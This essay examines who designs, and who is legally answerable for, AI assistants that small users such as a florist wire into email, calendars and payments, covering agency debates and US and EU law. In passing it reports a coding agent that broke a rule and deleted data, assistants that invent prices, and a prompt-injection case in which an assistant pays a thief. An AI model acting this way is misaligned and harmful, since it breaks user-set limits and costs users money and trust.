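Research on programming by non-programmers gives good reason to name the florist as the designer. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a 2011 survey by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, defines end-user programming by its purpose, as programming that people do mainly to get a result for themselves, whatever their skill. By this definition, a professional who writes a quick script for her own use is doing end-user programming, while a beginner who builds a website for somebody else has started to do something different.

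They also define a program broadly, as any set of specifications that takes variable inputs and that a computing device can carry out. They count rules for sorting email, and even setting a video recorder. The florist built her n8n workflow for her own shop, and it acts on emails she hasn't received yet, so she has written a program.

The survey also explains why this doesn't feel like designing. It borrows the phrase "silent designers" for people who have no training in design and often see no benefit in it. They tend to discover what they want, and what the software allows, while building. They are overconfident in their testing and fix faults as they find them. By this account, working without a plan is normal for end-user programmers and doesn't disqualify the florist as a designer.

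Ma and colleagues also give some support. In the posts they studied about OpenClaw, the things people valued were disproportionately tied to conditions that users set around the agent, such as what it could reach, what it cost and when it had to ask. The underlying model did not stand out in this way. Users therefore seem to care a good deal about the parts they control, though caring about a setting doesn't prove that they chose it.

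The obvious objection is that adjusting somebody else's program isn't the same as writing one. Ko and colleagues themselves distinguish configuring, which means setting an existing program's options, from modifying its code. In the first case, the florist only configured, and she left most of the options unchanged.

A defender can answer that the owner of a video recorder also only sets options, and the survey counts that as programming. This argument covers any arrangement in which the florist specifies what should happen in future, including a ChatGPT task with a trigger, but not a default she never saw. A spreadsheet formula also always gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas an agent picks its own steps, a difference that was hard to anticipate when the survey came out in 2011. The florist has therefore specified much less of the behaviour than someone who writes a spreadsheet.

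The survey gives another reason to hold the template's author responsible. When people share a program they wrote for themselves, they need to plan for a wider range of uses, and design and testing matter more. Ko and colleagues treat this as a sliding scale, with no sharp line between five users and fifty. A florist who posts her workflow online has moved along that scale, even if uploading the file took ten seconds and she never thinks about it again.

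### The platform as designer

Users build their assistants from options that somebody else chose. Ko and colleagues mention Yahoo Pipes, a service for combining news feeds, and Apple's Automator, both of which limited people to a fixed set of operations. The options also vary between services. Fastmail, for example, lets its users withhold permission to send, whereas ChatGPT's Gmail connection requires them to grant every permission or none. Two florists who want the same thing could end up with different assistants only because they had different options.

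Defaults give a company more influence than menus do, because they take effect even when the user chooses nothing. On this view, the company that decided when ChatGPT asks for approval designed its most important behaviour, and the florist filled in some details.

One argument against counting the provider as the designer is that it supplies the parts but doesn't decide how people combine them, just as a piano maker decides which notes are available but doesn't compose the music. xAI offered links to bank accounts and Slack, but Mac chose to use both. If offering the parts were enough, n8n would be the designer of thousands of workflows its staff have never seen.

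The comparison with pianos fails for defaults, because a piano does nothing until someone plays it. If the florist never changed the approval setting, only OpenAI chose it. OpenAI can also see which accounts she has combined, whereas a piano maker doesn't know what its customers play. The case for counting the platform as the designer is therefore strong for approval settings, weaker for combinations of accounts, and weakest for n8n, where a workflow sends email only if someone has added a step that sends it.

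### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Another answer is that nobody designed the assistant. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The copied template raises the same problem, because each contributor could truthfully say that their own part worked. The template's author wrote a prompt that calls for a complete answer, n8n supplied a working Gmail step, the model developer trained a model that fills in plausible details, and the florist connected her account.

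The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to deserve responsibility for it. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know and control what it does.

The two problems differ in whether the contributors could have foreseen the failure by pooling what they knew beforehand. Here, they would have known enough between them to see that the assistant might double-book the bride, so this is a problem of many hands.

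The coding agent at PocketOS comes closer to Matthias's responsibility gap. It broke a rule that it could still quote, and nobody in a meeting could have predicted that it would do so on that day. But the people at that meeting would have known that models sometimes break rules, and they could have withheld the permission to delete. True gaps seem rarer than Matthias's argument implies, at least as long as somebody can limit what an assistant can do.

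The main problem with the view that nobody is the designer is that it seems to apply to bridges too, and bridges have designers despite having far more contributors than the florist's assistant. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution rather than conclude that nobody was responsible.

But on a bridge, somebody has the job of checking that the parts work together. Nobody has that job for the florist's assistant, and none of the people who contributed to it considered the whole. As a claim about design, this seems right for the first and third cases, but somebody could still be at fault. A shop owner who hires a stranger for the counter without an interview knows that she can't predict what he will tell customers.

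### The person who clicked

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automated systems, worried less that no one would be held responsible for an accident than that the wrong person would be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the people who operate these systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

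Approval cards could easily do the same to the florist. If she taps "Allow" on an email with the wrong date, the record shows that a person approved it. The experiments on approval suggest that her click is weak evidence of a considered decision, but it may look stronger in a later dispute. Adding more approval gates could therefore protect her customers better but also leave her with more of the blame.

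One could object that the florist has much more control than Elish's operators, because she can disconnect her Gmail account in a minute, while a pilot can't redesign the cockpit mid-flight.

However, the florist's control is mostly the ability to disconnect the account, which helps only if she suspects a problem before it happens. She can't see how ChatGPT classifies a message. Elish's idea therefore fits her fairly well if she kept the default settings, but badly if she had read a month of drafts and then changed the last step of her workflow from "create draft" to "send", because then she had the information and made the decision.

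This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about calling every user a designer. Calling the florist a designer credits her for her own arrangement, but it can also credit her with choices that somebody else made by setting a default.

### Drexler on services that need not become an agent

An older debate about advanced AI bears on whether an agent can exist without anyone designing it. In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal.

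In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed picturing very capable AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text. He wrote that "agency is optional" in such a world. He was answering people who pictured very capable AI as a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

Part of Drexler's argument concerns rational choice theory. A rational agent acts as though it were maximising a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Drexler points out that a system can meet the formal conditions for this trivially, for instance by never doing anything. And a set of rational services need not behave like one rational agent. Two services can compete, one can criticise the other's proposals, and a client can consult either separately, none of which is possible if they are a single agent.

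Drexler warns that services working together could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and he sees no bright line between agents and other systems. So he isn't claiming that services add up to an agent only if somebody builds one, and an agent that nobody planned wouldn't refute him.

Drexler also expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategic decisions, because these allow more time and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options just as well. Where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading, competition favours handing control to software.

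The florist's drafts folder works this way, because the model proposes a reply and she decides whether to send it. But in her shop the two kinds of decision are hard to separate. Confirming a delivery time is minor and benefits from a quick answer, while agreeing to a third wedding on a full Saturday is one of the most strategic decisions she makes. Both replies go out through the same email tool, and permission to send covers both.

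In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that AI has continued to develop in the direction he described. He says so-called agentic workflows organise work on particular tasks rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. His model is a well-run institution, in which some systems propose plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out tasks within set budgets, and others check the results. He has also argued that when an AI system's aims are imperfect, separating roles and working in small steps makes failures less catastrophic.

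The Gmail template that saves drafts keeps the roles separate in this way. Once the florist swaps in an AI Agent node with a tool for sending, a single model plans, decides and acts, so the separation Drexler relies on is gone.

### Branwen on the pull towards agency

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will keep making that sort of change. The essay takes its terms from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by working out which action would best serve some aim. A tool then presents the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action, which is almost exactly the difference between "create draft" and "send".

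The first part of the argument is economic. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, Branwen notes, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The florist's workflow is a more extreme case. If the model writes a reply in ten seconds and the draft then waits nine hours for her to wake up, removing her approval saves nine hours, compared with nine seconds from making the model ten times faster.

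People also want results more than advice. In Branwen's example, people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions. As software improves, the person checking it may even do harm. Chess players once beat computers by choosing among moves that a program suggested. By about 2007, Branwen says, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games between these human-computer teams, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

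The second part of the essay claims that the ability to act makes AI better at thinking, since a system that can choose which information to gather will learn more from it. Most of the examples come from training neural networks, but a modest version of the claim applies to the florist. An assistant that can look up orders writes better replies, so she has a reason to give it more access even if she only wants drafts.

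*Tools want to become agents* argues that when somebody asks a capable AI for the best plan, the plan may well include using the AI itself as an agent, since it is one of the available resources. This bears on the workflow ChatGPT wrote for the florist. She asked how to deal with enquiries outside opening hours, and having a model answer them is a sensible suggestion that requires no hidden motive. But it means that the software can propose removing her from the process, and she only has to accept.

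The development from the plug-ins of 2023 to the dots of 2026 mostly supports Branwen, who was describing what people are likely to pay for. Drexler is right that the systems consist of many parts that people could arrange differently, but he was describing what is possible.

### One permission at a time

The florist chose every step, but she may not have meant to build an agent. In the same way, someone who takes on one extra client each month can end up working seventy hours a week without ever deciding to.

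Her access to data grows gradually, but standing authority over a given action begins at a definite moment, when the last of its three conditions falls into place. That can happen in at least three ways:

- She changes "create draft" to "send", knowing what the change does.
- She taps "Always allow" on a card because she wants one email to go out, and later emails come with it.
- She does nothing. The assistant's maker changes a default, as Anthropic is doing by making Auto the standard mode on most plans, and her assistant can now act where it used to ask.

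Only the first case is fully deliberate construction. In the third, she fails both the choice and intention tests for the step that mattered.

The "Always allow" case is harder. One way to judge it is to ask whether she would have agreed at the start if somebody had described an assistant that reads strangers' emails and answers them in her name while she sleeps. If so, the small steps led to a setup she wanted; if not, she consented step by step to something she would have refused if asked plainly. The test is imperfect because people change their minds, as Yan's participants did, and a month of accurate drafts is a good reason to trust an assistant more.

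Drexler could reply that the florist's AI assistant is still a service, since it performs one bounded task after another. That is plausible for a workflow that answers emails, but less so for a dot, which keeps working on a goal between conversations. If the assistant isn't a service, he would have to count it among the unintended agents he warned about. His argument allows for such agents, but calling agents "optional" then means only that someone paying attention could have avoided building one. The florist works alone, without the staff that his model institutions employ to pay that kind of attention.

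Branwen's behaviour is easier to explain, because each permission saves her some time. This view has more trouble explaining why some approval gates remain. ChatGPT still asks before it pays with her card, and one OpenClaw user was content with a rule that nothing goes out without a human. The essay allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that the pressure never goes away. Even constant pressure wouldn't make Branwen's choice somebody else's, just as a busy season doesn't excuse a florist who takes too many orders. But the same pressure acts on the companies, which compete to interrupt their users less, and if a user never opens the settings, the companies' choices may have shaped her agent more than her own did.

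## Who is answerable under law and contract

Courts and regulators look at who used an assistant, in whose name it acted and who supplied it. They rarely need to know who designed it. A florist who connects an assistant to her own accounts is therefore usually the first to be held answerable for what it does, even if she neither chose nor intended it.

### Promises made by software

Suppose the florist's workflow tells the bride that last year's price still holds, and she relies on it. The closest decided case is the Canadian *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.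 The small-claims decision binds no other court, but the same argument is unlikely to work for the florist.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has enacted, though New York has its own law. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. This definition fits an assistant with standing authority quite well. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

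Under the act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results, so "I never saw that email" is a poor defence. The drafters foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to adapt the definition. A lawyer for the florist could argue that a model that invents a discount goes beyond what the drafters meant by a tool in 1999. No US court appears to have accepted that argument for a small business's own assistant.

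Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

Suppose the florist wants four rolls of ribbon at $10 each, and her assistant orders forty, for $400. If she had typed "40" herself on a site with no confirmation page, section 10 would probably let her out of the purchase. But the section covers an error "made by the individual", so read literally, it doesn't cover the assistant's error. She could argue that her tool's error is her own, which would be consistent with holding her to what the tool does. That argument might still fail, because most online shops show a basket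 before payment, which gave the assistant a chance to check the order.

The remaining option is the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets a buyer out of a contract if the seller had reason to know about her mistake. But a ribbon supplier would see nothing odd in a florist buying forty rolls. The supplier's returns policy will probably matter more to her than any of these rules.

### Who bears a mistaken $400 payment

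Whether she can get the money back from her bank is a separate question. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, limits a customer's losses from an "unauthorised" transfer, meaning one that another person started without actual authority and from which the customer got no benefit.

Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the florist paid from the shop's account, the rule does not protect her, and she depends mostly on her agreement with the bank and the card network's policies. A hobbyist who ordered the same ribbon from a personal account would at least be covered.

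Under an exception that matters to the hobbyist, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer is fully liable.

| How $400 left the hobbyist's account | Status under Regulation E | Loss before any refund from the shop |
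|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist approved the order on screen | Authorised | $400 |
| The assistant had permission to buy ribbon and bought too much | Probably authorised | Probably $400 |
| The assistant paid after the hobbyist had told the bank to stop its payments | Probably unauthorised | Probably $0 |
| A thief used the card number, and the hobbyist reported it within 60 days of the statement | Unauthorised | $0 |

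If the thief had stolen the card itself, the hobbyist could lose $50 even if they reported the theft within two business days. If they reported it later, they could lose the full $400, but only if the payment came after those two days and the bank showed that a prompt report would have prevented it.

The second row is the main concern for people with assistants, and the law there is unsettled. The definition refers to a "person", and software isn't one. A bank could make two arguments, and the customer loses under either. It could say that the customer authorised the payment by starting it with a tool. Or it could treat the company that runs the assistant as the person, and say that the customer had supplied the card to that company.

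The best reply is that the exception was written for people the customer knows and can judge, and that permission to buy four rolls did not cover forty. But the commentary's example of a co-worker who exceeds his instructions closely resembles this case, which weakens that reply. If the hobbyist keeps the ribbon, the bank can also argue that he or she benefited from the purchase.

Prompt injection makes liability even harder to assign. Federal guidance treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief tricks a customer into revealing card details and then uses them, but a payment that the thief persuades the customer to send generally counts as authorised. If an assistant obeys a hidden instruction and pays the thief, the payment looks more like the second case, although the customer was never deceived and may not have known about it. No court appears to have decided which comparison is right.

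Proof may matter as much as definitions. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, South (2025) warns that agents often act "indistinguishably from users", which leaves gaps in accountability. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. A record of the customer's usual login from the usual account would help, and the customer might have only a chat history to dispute it.

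Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. Federal law caps the holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, including on business cards, so a credit card is the safer choice for anything the florist's assistant can reach. However, use isn't "unauthorised" if whoever used the card had even apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's own conduct made the authority look real to others. Saving a card where an assistant can use it might well create apparent authority.

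A user who approves a payment on Wallet's approval screen is answerable for it. If a florist confirms a payment for forty rolls with her fingerprint, she has authorised it, even if she only glanced at the screen.

### What the companies' terms leave with the user

She might instead try to recover the $400 from the assistant's maker, but the makers' standard terms are written to prevent this. The figures below come from the US consumer terms that applied in 2025. Companies revise these terms often, and the version in force when the assistant acted will usually govern a dispute.

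OpenAI supplied ChatGPT "as is", told users to check its output, and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap was $240. Anthropic used the same formula with six months instead of 12, so the same subscriber's cap was $120. Its terms also made users responsible for actions Claude took on their instructions and warned that those actions might not work as intended. Meta's general terms, which predate Muse, capped liability at $100 or a year's payments, so someone using a free product could claim at most $100.

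To recover any money up to these caps, the florist would first have to show that the company had broken the contract or some other duty, and a disclaimer of all warranties makes that difficult. She also faces a risk that the hobbyist doesn't, because OpenAI's terms required businesses to indemnify it, which means covering its costs if an outsider sued it over the business's use of the service. If a customer sued both of them over a leaked address, OpenAI could ask the florist to pay its lawyers.

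The automation platforms had less reason to mention an assistant's judgement, because their customers build the workflows. Zapier's terms left customers responsible for how they used the service and disclaimed responsibility for the outside apps it connects. The licence for the version of n8n that people run on their own computers offers no warranty and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. A florist whose workflow emails the wrong price would also struggle to identify a mistake by n8n, because the software sent the email it was told to send.

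All five companies therefore make users responsible for most of the consequences, although the law sometimes limits this. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. In the UK, a business can't use its terms to avoid its duty to provide consumer services with reasonable care and skill. Protection in the US is patchier and varies by state.

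These rules mostly protect consumers, and the florist isn't acting as one when she answers enquiries for her shop. The hobbyist can challenge a liability cap that the florist may have to accept, even if both bought the same plan on the same terms. Germany is a partial exception, because its courts also review standard terms between businesses. No court appears to have ruled on whether a liability cap in a consumer assistant's terms is enforceable when the assistant acted without approval.

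### Product liability in the EU

Product liability is harder to exclude by contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to have national rules in place by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. It is debatable how this applies to an assistant that its maker updates every week. A major update after the deadline could count as a new product, but a minor one probably won't.

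The directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or the maker's. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. An assistant's maker would therefore struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable that people would connect a mailbox.

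The kinds of damage are narrow, though. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, but leaves out property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. Three failures come out very differently:

- The assistant deletes the hobbyist's family photographs. This is covered, if a defect caused it.
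- It deletes the florist's order sheet. This isn't covered, because she uses the data for work.
- It buys $400 of unwanted ribbon for either of them. This isn't covered, because the loss is only money.

A leaked bank balance wouldn't qualify by itself either. The directive protects people well when an assistant physically hurts someone or wipes a home computer, but most failures users have reported are of other kinds.

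Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a connector for free is therefore not liable under these rules, but a company that builds the same code into a paid product is liable for defects in it. The exemption probably doesn't cover n8n, which people often call open source, because a commercial company supplies it and its licence restricts resale.

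Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial service, takes on the maker's liability. A substantial modification has to change the product's purpose or performance in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also create or increase a hazard. Connecting four accounts seems unlikely to qualify, since OpenAI offers the Gmail and Calendar connections itself. A florist who attached a home-made tool that controls the shop's heating would be in a weaker position.

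For losses the directive does not cover, people in the EU have to rely on contract, data-protection law or national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025.

### Provider or deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives duties to people in certain roles, and authorities can fine those who neglect them. It doesn't determine who pays for a wrong price. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's ordinary definitions cover agents, which aren't a separate category. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

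The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A deployer is one who uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity.

We can see how these work by comparing the florist, if her shop were in Dublin, with a hobbyist who grows dahlias and earns nothing from them.

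| | Florist | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Connects ChatGPT to a mailbox | Deployer | Neither |
| Builds an n8n workflow that answers email by itself | Deployer, arguably also provider | Not a deployer, arguably a provider |
| Gives that workflow away online | Arguably a provider, if this is part of her business | Probably not a provider on that ground |
| Has the assistant rank job applicants | Deployer of a high-risk system, possibly its provider | Hardly arises |

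The first row is the most settled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "authority" as responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. Technical control isn't necessary, so the florist is a deployer even if she doesn't understand the settings. Her employees aren't separate deployers if the shop is a company and they follow its instructions. The hobbyist isn't a deployer because the activity is personal, but would become one if the dahlias brought in money regularly.

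These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the text was to apply only after formal adoption in all languages.

Lawyers could disagree about the second row. Under the guidelines, a company is the provider of a chatbot it develops in-house for its own use, but the original maker remains the provider when a customer fits an existing system into its processes without modifications or extra components. The florist's workflow falls between these cases. She joined a model to prompts, a trigger and a mailbox, and the result signs emails in the shop's name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the company behind the model and the provider of an agent built on it can be different parties with different duties,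 which supports treating her as the provider. But she picked the components from a menu, and it would be strange to call that developing an AI system.

The definition of a deployer has an exception for personal use, but the definition of a provider doesn't. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a hobbyist who builds a workflow for a private inbox isn't a deployer but might be a provider. I doubt anyone intended this, and an authority would have little reason to pursue such a case, but no court has ruled out this reading. Giving the workflow away is safer, because supplying something "on the market" requires a commercial activity.

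Whether the florist has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI depends on which label applies to her. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must build in such a notice unless it is obvious that the system is AI. If she has replies saved as drafts, then reads and sends each one herself, the guidelines treat the customer as dealing with a person, but if the workflow sends its own replies, the customer is dealing directly with AI. Changing "create draft" to "send" can therefore create a legal duty as well as standing authority, and the duty remains even if she could step in.

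Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* adds that agents must be designed to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. A line at the foot of each email would meet most of this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, though authorities can take a small firm's size into account.

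### When a user takes over the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a user can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on much heavier duties for testing, documentation and oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when somebody puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

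Screening job applicants is usually high-risk, while answering enquiries about peonies is not. If the florist advertises for a Saturday assistant and asks ChatGPT to rank the 60 people who email her, she falls under the third route, even though she hasn't changed any settings.

Whether the florist becomes the provider depends on who decides the "intended purpose" of a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides it by choosing what to do with the tool, and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. But Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a maker advertises its assistant for hiring, it is hard to see how the florist has changed its intended purpose. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* warns that makers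 may not be able to avoid the provider's obligations just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for this kind of high-risk system begin to apply. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), official guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain were still in preparation in June 2026. An amendment in July requires the original provider to help the new provider with documents, known limitations and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A florist who ignored such a warning could take on a provider's duties without the documents she would need to fulfil them.

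### Customers' data and the household exemption

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to a person who handles data in a "purely personal or household activity". This exception almost certainly covers a hobbyist whose assistant sorts family email and keeps friends' addresses. The companies that supply the assistant still have to follow the law.

The exception is narrow. The Court of Justice refused to apply the equivalent earlier rule in 2003 to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. So if the hobbyist's assistant publishes a gardening club's membership list, the hobbyist may be answerable for it, even if no money changes hands. The AI Act's exception can give the opposite result. Under the Act's guidelines, it covers deepfakes that people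 share on social media in a personal capacity.

The florist can't use the household exemption for her customers' data. She decides why and how the shop uses it, which makes her the "controller", the party with the main responsibility. She needs a legal basis for letting an assistant read enquiries, and a suitable contract with any company that processes the data for her. OpenAI has offered such contracts with its business products, so a shop on a personal plan may not have one. If the assistant emails the full customer list to a delivery driver, she may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. Customers who suffer harm can claim compensation from her whether or not she approved the email.

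### What official guidance asks of a small shop

At the end of April 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance tells organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. In a passage quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, it also advises them to expect unexpected behaviour and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

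The agencies wrote their advice for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but its core also suits a shop with four staff. The florist could start with drafts, connect the order sheet only after a month without trouble, keep a copy of the sheet, and leave payments until last.

A person who connects an assistant to her accounts has a small further duty under EU law if she has employees. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This replaced a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, and under the new terms nobody has to guarantee what any individual knows. She could reasonably start by spending half an hour showing her staff which emails the assistant can send and how to switch it off.

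The agencies' guidance creates no legal duty, but it could matter in a negligence case. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, deployers know or ought to know that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions. On this view, the florist can't defend herself by saying that the particular mistake was unpredictable, because it is enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. They write mainly about large organisations, and a court would probably expect less of a florist than of a bank. They are also promoting their own system for controlling agents. But each widely reported failure strengthens their argument.

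They also say it is unsettled whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even when they took reasonable care. A court may decide a case against a maker first. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. The suit concerns alleged cyberattacks rather than misdirected emails, but when an assistant's maker points to its terms, users like the florist could cite a ruling on which safeguards are adequate.
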